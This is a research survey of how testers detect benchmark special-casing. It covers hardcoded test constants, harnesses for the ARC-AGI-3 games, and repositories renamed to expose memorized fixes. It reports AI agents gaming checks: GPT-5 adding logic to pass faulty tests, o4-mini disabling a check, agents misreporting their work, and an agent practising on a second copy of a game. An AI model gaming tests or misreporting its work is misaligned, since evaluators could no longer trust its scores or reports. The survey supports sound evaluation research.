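Programs and tests share many constants for innocent reasons. In the leap-year function, 100 and 400 belong in the code because they are part of the calendar rule, and they may well appear in the tests. 1900 is suspicious because no rule mentions it. Yao and colleagues give their audit agent several instructions for making this distinction:

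- Common values such as 0, an empty string or a standard error message are usually harmless. Unexplained checksums, exact expected outputs and values found only in the test data are not.
- If the task description specifies a constant, using it isn't hardcoding.
- A program may differ from the reference solution as long as it does what the description asks.
- If the evidence fits both an incomplete program and a deliberate trick, the agent should normally report an incomplete program. It may make the stronger claim if constants clearly match the tests, if the code checks whether it is being tested, or if the record of the work shows intent.

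Some matches remain debatable even with rules like these. In EvilGenie, GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged programs that computed the right answer and then printed it to the exact number of decimal places the tests expected. Gabor and colleagues counted those as false alarms. They also point out that programmers often handle special cases separately, and store the results of frequent or difficult calculations to save time. A table of correct results is harmless if the program also gets the right answer for everything outside the table.

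A tester who can edit the program can also delete the suspicious branch and rerun the visible tests. If the tests still pass, the branch wasn't needed to get those answers right, though it may have saved time. If they fail, the general algorithm can't handle those inputs by itself. That alone doesn't show cheating, since deleting the correct rule for century years would also make the test for 1900 fail. The tester still needs changed inputs such as 1800 and 2100, because the correct rule handles both and a stored answer for 1900 doesn't help with either.

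### What a reader can miss without the tests

The judges in EvilGenie saw the code but not the test cases. One faulty problem asked for positive integers, but a test expected the answer 3 and 0 for the input 27. GPT-5, working as a coding agent, added special logic to its program so that the faulty tests would pass. Many of the judges took this code for an honest mistake because they couldn't see that it matched a test. Comparing the program's behaviour on 27 with the test file would have made the match obvious.

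A few lines of special-case code are much harder to notice in a large codebase than in a contest program. They can look like ordinary handling of an unusual case, and the code around them may be good. Some contain no constant to compare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a task on SWE-bench Verified in which the software stopped with an error because a built-in check failed. The task description suggested removing the duplicate entries that caused the failure. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead, and its submission passed.

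CAISI found this case by using an AI tool to search records of its agents' actions, and people confirmed the results. o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks by fitting its code to the tests, either removing checks or adding logic for particular test cases. CAISI found no such cases for GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1, but warns that the tool may have missed some.

A record of the agent's work can show things that the finished program doesn't, such as the agent reading a test and then adding a constant that matches it. Yao and colleagues let their audit agent quote such records only as supporting evidence. They also tell it to distrust what coding agents write about their own work, because those agents often claim to have implemented things they haven't.

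## Agents built around known games, tested on unseen ones in ARC-AGI-3

Yao and colleagues could search submitted programs for suspicious constants. An agent that plays a game may leave no finished program to search, because a language model picks each move. The organizers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark therefore keep most of their games secret, so that agents have to play games their developers have never seen.

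### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games for AI agents, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and accepts a few kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The score depends on how many actions the agent uses compared with people playing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the level scores (h/a)², capped at 115%. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, and no game can score more than 100%. ARC Prize published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test models that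 run on their developers' servers, and keeps a further 55 fully private for its prize competition.

The games were easy for people and very hard for the AI models of early 2026. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it on their first attempt. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

### A perfect score from recorded moves

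ARC Prize released a harness that plays back recorded human moves to show how little a score on the public games proves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it scores 100% on every public game. In the key-and-fallback model, the key is the game's identity and the table holds a list of moves for each game. Playback works because the games are deterministic, so the same moves always have the same effect. The harness has no recording for a private game and no useful fallback.

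Anyone can build a program like this. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced the release of 342 step-by-step human replays of the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported results, includes ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness" with a score of 95.3%. This is probably the same program. The score might be below 100% because a recording that finishes every level can still lose points wherever the player used more actions than the baseline.

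### Overfitting to the games and to the format

ARC Prize distinguishes two ways an agent can overfit to its benchmark. *Task-specific overfitting* covers any agent whose makers knew the public games and then tested it on them, for example after training a model on those games or designing a harness after studying them. *Domain-specific overfitting* covers agents prepared for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on thousands of computer-generated imitations or writing strategies for such games into the harness.

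The playback harness is an extreme case of the first kind and clearly special-cases the public games. But not every agent in this category does, because a designer who has studied the public games may also learn something that helps with others. An agent with only the second kind of overfitting doesn't need to recognize any particular game, and could do well on private ones. Whether to call it a general solver depends on what its developers claim. The same question came up with ATI's improvement for games built on the Quake III engine.

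ARC Prize wants to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for, so it tries to discount both kinds of preparation. At launch, it gave every model on its official leaderboard the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. ARC Prize also said it would never report public scores there.

### The Duke harness on TR87 and BP35

ARC Prize defended its ban on special harnesses with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, called ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen at the time. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search its own history of moves and boards, because 64 × 64 grids quickly fill a model's context window. The model solved all three target games with this harness in about as many actions as people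 needed.

On the full set, the results for Opus 4.6 varied enormously:

| Game | No harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*ARC-AGI-3* calls this "clear evidence" that such harnesses' "performance on seen environments does not translate to unseen environments". But neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three target games. If the researchers hadn't seen TR87, the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game and counts against the conclusion. The zero on BP35 shows that the harness didn't help there, but not that it had been relying on recognition, because there was no earlier score on BP35 to compare it with.

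A fair test would compare the harness's gain on the three target games with its average gain on the other 22, but the paper gives neither number. The two results do support the weaker claim that a harness can greatly improve a model's performance on one game and do nothing for another, so a developer who tests on three games learns little about the rest. They also support ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the games' format didn't limit the model, since Opus 4.6 solved TR87 through the same interface.

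The Duke team has since published its own account of a later version in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The harness writes every board, action and result to a log file, which the model searches with code. The model's instructions are only about 30 lines long. The team compared the harness with the same coding agent without the log on all 25 public games, allowing 500 actions per game. The log raised the average score by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 reached 42.4%.

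Fox and colleagues attribute the differences between games to how much the player has to remember. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, the current board shows nearly everything the player needs, and the agent did well with or without the log. If they are right, the harness helps with games that require more memory, whether or not its designers had seen them.

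By then the team had access to all 25 games, so these results don't test the agent on unseen ones. The same four researchers' earlier entry on the community leaderboard, "Read-Grep-Bash Agent", dated 13 March 2026, comes closer to such a test. It is listed at 50.2% on the public set. Even with perfect scores on the three target games, an agent would have to average about 43% on the other 22 to reach that score. If this was still the harness built around three games, much of its benefit carried over to the others.

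BP35 also seems to be hard for other agents. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran four versions of a different agent on it with GPT-5.4, at two levels of reasoning effort. Six of the eight attempts scored below 2%, and the best scored 24.67%. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, one of his agents finished every level. When Fox and colleagues ran their harness with Anthropic's Fable 5, BP35 cost $298, more than four times the average for a game. Taking the better of up to two runs per game, they averaged 97.4% over the 25 games, so their score on BP35 must have been at least a third. Rodionov's results are a rough control, and they suggest that Opus 4.6 scored zero because the game was too difficult for it.

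### Five games for development, twenty for testing

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, though AI models rather than people wrote the harnesses. Each model built a harness, played five public games with it, received the scores and records of play, and revised the harness twice. Lehmann and Vahdati also tested every version on the other 20 public games, which never influenced a revision. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, which gave 27 harnesses.

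| Average score | First version | After two revisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.1 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.5 | 27.3 | 2.8 |

The first column gives the scores before any revision, which the Duke experiment lacked. At that stage the agents scored nearly the same on both groups of games, so the groups were about equally difficult for them. The final scores were 7.2 points lower on held-out games than on development games. Subtracting the 1.6-point gap that existed before revision leaves 5.6 points of improvement that didn't carry over, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 9.8.

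Even this doesn't measure special-casing. If one kind of puzzle is common among the development games, a revision that makes the agent better at that kind will help most on those games, even if no code recognizes a game. With only five development games, the estimate also depends on which ones they are. It ranges from 3.0 to 7.8 points when Lehmann and Vahdati leave out one at a time. A difference of a few points for a single harness means very little, because when they ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points.

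The gain of 2.8 points on held-out games could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4. The models always kept their latest revision, even when it was worse than the one before. Choosing the version that did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

### Harness gains that carry over

An improvement that carries over to unseen games isn't special-casing, however much human work went into the harness. A log of past moves, for example, is useful in any game where the past matters. *ARC-AGI-3* partly concedes this when it says that better harnesses have economic value. It expects the most general ideas to end up inside the models, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. ARC Prize objects to crediting the model with intelligence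 that a person put into the harness, and that objection applies even when the harness works on every private game.

Testing a harness on other games can show whether it suits only ARC-AGI-3. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The researchers tested the harness on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, Schema won 19 of the 21 public games and a basic harness won 11. At maximum effort, Schema won all 21 and the basic harness won 19. Schema therefore helped outside ARC-AGI-3, but it helped less when the model ran at higher effort.

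Fox and colleagues tested theirs on NetHack, an old dungeon game that takes thousands of moves and ends when the player dies. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, with the log carried over from one game to the next. The best result in each series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, on a scale based on how often human players who got that far went on to win. The log gave only a modest advantage in the first game of each series, when there was nothing yet to carry over. All five games used the same random seed, so part of the later gain may come from remembering a dungeon the agent had already explored. Remembering the dungeon is also a way of recognizing a known input, but the agent learned that input during the test, which was designed to measure that kind of learning.

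### Near-perfect scores on the public games

By the end of July 2026, several teams had reported almost perfect scores on the 25 public games. The ARC Prize community leaderboard lists 100.0% for Tycho, by Lehmann, Vahdati and a colleague, 99.9% for Ryan Brown's Retrodict, and 99.0% for an agent by Rodionov. Zeng and colleagues report 99.2% for Schema with Fable 5. None of these scores comes from private games, so the developers could study every game their agents were tested on.

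The models may also have learned about the games in training, since some of them came out after ARC Prize had published the public set. Zeng and colleagues' comparisons make it unlikely that the models had simply memorized winning moves. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% in a basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema. A model that had memorized the winning moves should have done well in both. Vaguer knowledge is harder to rule out, because a model might have learned a game's rules imperfectly and be able to use them only when the harness helps it keep track of the board.

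### Hiding the name of the game

Rodionov tried to stop his agent from identifying the games. In early versions of his set-up, the agent could find a game's true identifier, look for information on the web, or start a second copy of the game and practise there without the moves counting. He had found a clear case of the agent getting at information it shouldn't have had, and an apparent case of practising on a second copy. For the published experiments he ran the agent in an isolated environment with these changes:

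- The game's identifier no longer appeared in any file, setting or message that the agent could see.
- Nothing in the environment mentioned ARC or ARC-AGI.
- The agent had no web search or general internet access.
- The game server refused to start a second copy of the game.

This is a version of HardOCP's Quake test in which the name is removed instead of altered. Under these conditions GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.97% and finished all 183 levels. Rodionov still describes the result as "public-set saturation only" and calls for a test on secret or newly generated games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games, and even without the name, a model could recognize a game from the picture on the screen or the way the pieces move.

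ARC Prize had already seen a model recognize an earlier version of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles about coloured grids, which a model receives as tables of digits. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving one of these puzzles. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The example shows that Gemini could recognize the benchmark from the puzzle's format alone, but it doesn't show that Gemini knew the answers.

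A tester could disguise the public games more thoroughly by changing the colours and mirroring the board left to right. New colours should make little difference to an honest player, since the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go". Mirroring swaps the left and right moves in the solution, so the playback harness would run into walls. But an agent that had remembered a game's rules could apply them just as well to the mirrored version, and only a new game would put it at a disadvantage.

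### GPT-6 Astra on games it hadn't seen

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, whose games the public can't see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness and 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, gives Astra everything it needs to play, but Astra has to record anything it will need later in notes that ARC Prize can read. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's internal reasoning, which ARC Prize can't see, from move to move, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

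| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, still a gap of about 36 points. The gap is not evidence of special-casing, because the games are the same in both columns and the Provider Adapter adds only better memory, not knowledge of games. Memory seems to have been the main obstacle, since with the Provider Adapter Astra scored at least 96.7% even with no reasoning effort. If another agent's developers had reported a 36-point rise from a new harness on public games alone, nobody could have told whether it came from better memory or from knowledge of those games.

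ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under equal conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. The leaderboard will now report both scores, so the ban on harnesses has loosened since the spring, but only for general-purpose features. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

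Two doubts remain about the 99.9%. ARC Prize has to send the semi-private games to the companies' servers to test their models, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk that they leak. The fully private games are better protected, but ARC Prize reserves them for its competition. The score also can't rule out domain-specific preparation, since a company that trained its model on thousands of similar games would do better on the private ones without having seen any of them.

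### Why a drop on the private games is hard to interpret

An agent that scores 99% on the public games and 50% on the private ones looks suspicious. But *ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize made the private games "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" and deliberately different in kind. They use a wider range of rules, few of which appear in the public games. At least three things could therefore contribute to the drop:

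- The agent, or its harness, recognized the public games.
- The private games are harder.
- The private games use kinds of rule that the agent's developers hadn't prepared for.

The scoring divides the human baseline by the agent's actions, which corrects for some of the extra difficulty. A level that takes everybody twice as many actions doesn't lower the agent's score. The scoring can't correct for a rule that people eventually work out and the agent never does, since an unfinished level scores zero. A control solver that had the same public score but wasn't built around the public games would show how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty. Lehmann and Vahdati avoid the problem by using equally difficult groups of games, but all of their games are public.

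ARC Prize had a good reason for making the sets different. In the earlier ARC benchmarks the private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this had probably happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Private games that closely match the public ones would give a cleaner measure of special-casing, but would be easier to prepare for in this way. (How to build fresh sets of matched difficulty is a question for the section on the size of a drop.)

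The extra difficulty of the private games can make an agent look as if it special-cases the public games when it doesn't. It can't make an agent that depends on special cases do well, so a high score on the private games is much more informative than a low one. If the games didn't leak, Astra's 99.9% is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on recognizing particular games, and the evidence is stronger the harder the private games are.

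### The Kaggle competition

ARC Prize's Kaggle competition scores every entry on hidden games. ARC Prize ran a small version in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three private ones. The winning entry scored 12.58% on the private games. It used a neural network that learned during play which actions would change the picture, so it searched for a solution instead of relying on stored knowledge of the games.

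The 2026 competition awarded its first milestone prize for entries submitted by 30 June, and the second was due to close on 30 September. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three winners of the first, which all use small models that run locally. Tufa Labs, which came first, found that hand-made tools made its model play worse. The third-placed entry, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, could generate several possible moves and choose between them, but it did best with those features switched off.

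Murad also reported that his tests on the public games did not predict his leaderboard position well. The agent may have been fitted too closely to the public games, but the same thing could happen without overfitting if the leaderboard games were harder and less familiar.

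## Coding agents tested on renamed and rewritten repositories

ARC Prize can keep its games secret, but most benchmarks for coding agents use real bugs from public projects whose developers have already published the fixes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such fixes from twelve popular Python repositories (a repository is a project's complete collection of code), according to the research organization Epoch AI. The agent receives the repository as it was before the fix and a written description of the problem, called an issue. A company that trains a language model on public code has probably included the repository, and often the fix too. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports that 94% of the tasks in the full SWE-bench were older than the training cut-offs of the models tested at the time.

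If a model remembers a fix, there is no code branch that recognizes the benchmark for testers to find, and they can't detect the memory from the submission either. Yao and colleagues' search for suspicious constants would find nothing, because the remembered fix is correct and was written by the project's own developers. The record of the agent's actions is also ambiguous, since an agent that opens the faulty file immediately may remember the bug, know the project well or have understood the issue. Testers can still rename things, as HardOCP did with Quake III.

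### One bug under two sets of names

Let p(R) be the probability that an agent fixes the bug in repository R, and let R′ be a changed version of R. The metamorphic relation is:

R′ behaves like R ⇒ p(R′) = p(R)

To behave like R, R′ must have the same bug. Once the tests use the new names, R′ must fail the tests that R fails and pass those that R passes. The relation is about probabilities because an agent may fix the same bug in only seven runs out of ten. One success on R and one failure on R′ don't violate the relation, so the tester has to run both versions several times and allow for run-to-run variation.

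Suppose a program for school records crashes when a class has no scores. A tester renames the file, the function and the test, and rewords the issue:

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| File | `records/scores.py` | `gradebook/marks.py` |
| Function | `average_score(scores)` | `mean_mark(marks)` |
| Code | `return sum(scores) / len(scores)` | `return sum(marks) / len(marks)` |
| Test name | `test_average_score` | `test_mean_mark` |
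| Test | `average_score([]) == 0` | `mean_mark([]) == 0` |
| Issue | "average_score crashes for a class with no scores" | "Error when I call mean_mark on an empty list" |
| Error message | `ZeroDivisionError` | `ZeroDivisionError` |

The published fix returns 0 for an empty list. A model that reproduced it word for word would try to edit `records/scores.py`, which no longer exists, and would use a variable called `scores`, which the new function doesn't have. Because the path, the identifiers and the wording of the issue have changed, the model can no longer use them to recall the fix.

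After the renaming, the code still divides a sum by a length, and the error message is the same. A programmer who has never seen the bug needs those clues to fix it, so the tester can't remove them. But a model could also use them to recognize the bug, and if it remembered the idea of the fix, it could apply it under the new names and pass.

### Renaming a whole Java project

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology based on work done during an internship at JetBrains, describes CodeCocoon, a tool that renames classes, methods and variables throughout a Java project. CodeCocoon uses the code analysis from IntelliJ, JetBrains' programming editor, to find every use of a particular method. A plain text replacement would also change unrelated things with the same name.

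CodeCocoon doesn't rename anything that software outside the project may depend on, such as standard methods like `toString`, classes that an external framework manages, and public methods that nothing in the project calls. For each remaining name, GPT-5 mini generates several replacements with a similar meaning, and CodeCocoon uses one that doesn't clash with an existing name. It renames about 900 identifiers per task and skips a few percent.

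The hidden tests must use the same new names as the project, so CodeCocoon works in two passes:

1. It renames the original project and saves each old name with its replacement in a memory file.
2. It takes another copy of the original project, adds the benchmark's tests, and renames everything according to the memory file.

The difference between the two results is the renamed set of tests. GPT-5 mini then puts the new names into the issue and a description of any classes or methods the agent has to add. It is instructed to change nothing else, so the rest of the issue keeps its published wording.

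Drăgoi also made two kinds of structural change. The first rewrites the control flow, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, swapping the two branches of an `if` and negating its condition, or writing `a > b` as `b < a`. The second reorders the methods within each class, using whichever of ten random orders moves them furthest in total, measured by Σ|new position − old position|.

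In some projects with several sub-projects, CodeCocoon missed a few uses of a renamed method, so the code no longer compiled. Drăgoi had Claude Code repair the errors reported by `mvn clean test`, the command that builds the project and runs its tests. A person then checked that the repairs changed only names and left no compilation errors. Drăgoi doesn't report applying the published fix to the changed projects and running the tests, which would be the most direct check that each variant still has a solution. The agents' high scores on the variants suggest that most of the variants do.

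### No drop for Claude Code or Codex

Drăgoi used 25 tasks, 18 from Yasson, a library that converts between Java objects and JSON, and seven from Google's Java library for cloud storage. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex with GPT-5.1-codex. Each agent attempted every version of a task ten times, though Codex had only 24 of the tasks. The versions are cumulative, so the last row below includes all the changes:

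| Version | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| Renamed | 92.3% | 87.2% |
| Control flow also changed | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| Methods also reordered | 91.8% | 87.7% |

The differences are smaller than the variation between identical runs, whose scores had an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Much of that variation came from runs that scored zero because the code didn't compile. Among the runs that did compile, every changed version scored within 0.3 points of the original.

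Both agents tended to read more code in the fully changed projects, about 16% more lines for Claude Code and 14% more for Codex, though the Claude Code figure comes from only 13 tasks. Drăgoi suggests that the agents relied less on memory and more on what they had just read. They could also run the code, see what went wrong and try again, so a wrong first guess did little harm.

The result is good news for a developer who wants to rename things without confusing an agent. It is weaker evidence about memory, for several reasons:

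- The score is the percentage of tests that pass. Most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests, including many that pass before the fix, so a patch that compiles but leaves the bug in place could still score well.
- CodeCocoon changed only the files in the published fix and those up to two steps away from them, so the agents could still read familiar code elsewhere. It also doesn't rename packages, the folders that group Java classes, and these often contain the project's name.
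- Drăgoi didn't measure whether the models remembered these particular fixes. If they didn't, there was nothing for renaming to disrupt.

### Bigger drops on older bugs

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that shares two researchers with the thesis, did find a drop. It tested seven language models without an agent's tools. Each model received a faulty Java function, a failing test and the error report, and had to write a corrected function in a single attempt. The study changed the code in ways similar to Drăgoi's, replacing names with synonyms and making small rewrites to the control flow.

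The bugs came from two collections, Defects4J and GitBug-Java. Defects4J is old and widely used, so the models had probably seen many of its fixes. GitBug-Java contains bugs from January to October 2023, around the end of the training data for the three models compared on it. Those models were therefore less likely to have seen its fixes, though they may have seen some.

| Model | Change on Defects4J | Change on GitBug-Java |
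|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 points | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 points | +1.8 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.8 points | −8.7 points |

The largest drop on Defects4J was 16 points, for Llama 3.1. Claude's successes on one Defects4J bug fell from ten in ten attempts to none. The GitBug-Java figures are based on 37, 17 and 15 bugs, and none of those changes is statistically significant.

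Part of the drop comes from how De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs. They counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. If a model has a 5% chance of fixing each bug in a large group, it will fix about 40% of them at least once in ten tries, and its average success rate on that 40% will be about 12%. If it tried the same unchanged bugs again, the rate would go back to 5%. This selection effect matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2, which fell from 14% to 6%, and much less for Claude, which started at 77%.

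The researchers also measured how predictable each of the four open models found the original file, since a model usually finds text it has seen before easy to predict. The drop was largest for the fifth of bugs with the most predictable files, as expected if memory had helped. But for three of the models, the drop grew again among bugs with the least predictable files, where memory is an unlikely explanation.

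### The same agents' tasks in a disguised SWE-bench

Exploring a project and running tests, which Drăgoi thought protected agents from the drops seen in bare models, appears to protect them only partly on SWE-bench Verified. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with several models on the 500 original tasks and on versions changed in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files and identifiers, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug.

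To test renaming, the researchers left the real repository unchanged but showed the agent only new names. A program translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them, and the researchers then tested the agent's fix in the original repository. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. People also inspected 100 examples of each kind of change.

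| Model | Original | Only renamed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, and rewording the issue caused almost none. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its drop isn't comparable with the others.

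One task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, concerned an issue with a method called `get_FOO_display`. In the original repository, the agent searched for that name in the folder `django/db/models` and quickly found the fault. In the variant, the folder was called `storage_engine/object_models` and the method name began with `render`. The agent submitted the same fix but took 217 actions instead of 37. Across all tasks, for the two models with a breakdown of extra actions, over 80% of those actions went into exploring the code.

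The drop could also have come from the changes themselves, for instance if the translation program sometimes garbled a correct fix. Chen and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the changes. This result would be expected if the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from familiarity, but the sample is small. GPT-5.4 mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

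### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

A tester can also check for recognition by withholding the repository. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the project's name and the issue, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the published fix. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76% of its answers correct.

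Some issues mention a path, and a model that knows a project's layout can often guess the file even for a bug it has never seen. The study therefore also collected 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which the models had probably seen in training too. The best result there was 53%. General knowledge of famous projects can therefore account for much of a model's score, and only the remaining 23 points of the earlier score need another explanation.

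Memory of the benchmark is a plausible one. Another is that people checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks by hand, so its issues may be clearer than those in the new sample. A second test by Liang and colleagues is harder to explain by clearer issues. They deleted the functions that the fix changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file, without giving the functions' names or parameters. On SWE-bench tasks, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the answers matched the real code, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

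Chen and colleagues tested whether models had memorized individual tasks by revealing each issue to a model piece by piece. People checked whether the model supplied correct details that it hadn't yet received. Each model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the fix or the tests. There was no comparison on new tasks, so some of the correct details could be good guesses, though actual lines of a fix are much harder to guess.

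Remembering the published fix is especially useful when a task's tests reject other correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

A model can fail to fix a bug even if it has seen the fix. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 such bugs, which none of the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified fixed. For 16 of them, the agents couldn't find the faulty code. When *BenchChecker* rescored a leading submission on the 174 tasks left after its filtering, the success rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, so the score didn't depend mainly on the tasks that the filter removed.

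### Knowing the project and knowing the fix

A model that knows where Django keeps its database code will do better on any Django bug, including one reported tomorrow. Human experts have the same advantage.

New tasks give a rough idea of how much such familiarity helps. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a benchmark of more recent issues, the best agent solved 22.96% of the tasks from SWE-bench's own repositories and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. If it hadn't seen the fixes, memory of them can't explain the difference of about four points, and a natural explanation is that the agent knew SWE-bench's projects better.

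That knowledge legitimately helps an agent that maintains Django, but it makes the score misleading for a company whose private code no model has seen. Renaming removes both kinds of knowledge at once, so a drop in score after renaming can't show which one the agent was using.

### When new names make the task harder

The main objection to renaming tests is that good names help everyone. If a tester renamed `average_score(scores)` to `f3(x1)`, a programmer could still work out what one line of code does. But in a project with hundreds of files, an agent that searched for "average" would find nothing and have to read file after file, so it would do worse even if it had never seen the project before.

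Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, show how much harder a task can become while the program behaves exactly as before. They made the changes deliberately difficult:

- They replaced direct imports, the lines that connect one file to another, with chains through four extra files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing and placed similar-looking fake files nearby.
- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

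On SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the agents opened nearly three times as many files. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model behind Claude Code in Drăgoi's test, fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues intended the extra difficulty, because they wanted to measure how well agents reason across files. Their method would be an unfair test for recognition, because an honest programmer would also struggle with the fake files.

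De Koning and colleagues cite earlier research in which unnatural changes caused a significant share of the altered answers. They tried to avoid this problem by using synonyms and changes that people had rated as natural. Drăgoi also asked for names with a similar meaning, and found no drop in performance.

The new names in Chen and colleagues' study are also real words, but they don't always mean the same thing as the originals. Their system splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. A query is a request for data and a ledger is a book of accounts, so the new name would mislead even a programmer who had never heard of Django. The models may therefore have lost some of the six or seven points because the new names were worse, rather than because they no longer recognized the code.

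Drăgoi's close synonyms caused no drop and these looser replacements did, but the choice of names may not explain the difference. The two studies also used different models, agents, programming languages and scoring, and Django is much better known than Yasson. Neither study gave the same agent both meaningful and meaningless names, though Drăgoi proposes trying deliberately confusing ones.

A direct comparison would test one agent on three versions of each repository, with the original names, close synonyms or random strings. Each version would be tested on well-known old bugs and on bugs reported after the model's release. If random strings lower the agent's scores equally on old and new bugs, and synonyms don't lower them on either, the agent needs meaningful names but doesn't depend on familiar ones. If synonyms lower scores only on the old bugs, loss of meaning is a poor explanation,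 because the names in the new-bug tests would have lost just as much meaning.

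## How large a drop counts as evidence of special-casing

Unhelpful new names can lower a coding agent's score even on code it has never seen, so a tester who finds a drop has to ask how much a program with no special-casing would have dropped on the same variants. The best evidence on this comes from solvers for propositional satisfiability (SAT), a simpler relative of the SMT problems that Weber scrambled.

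### Seven SAT solvers on twenty versions of each problem

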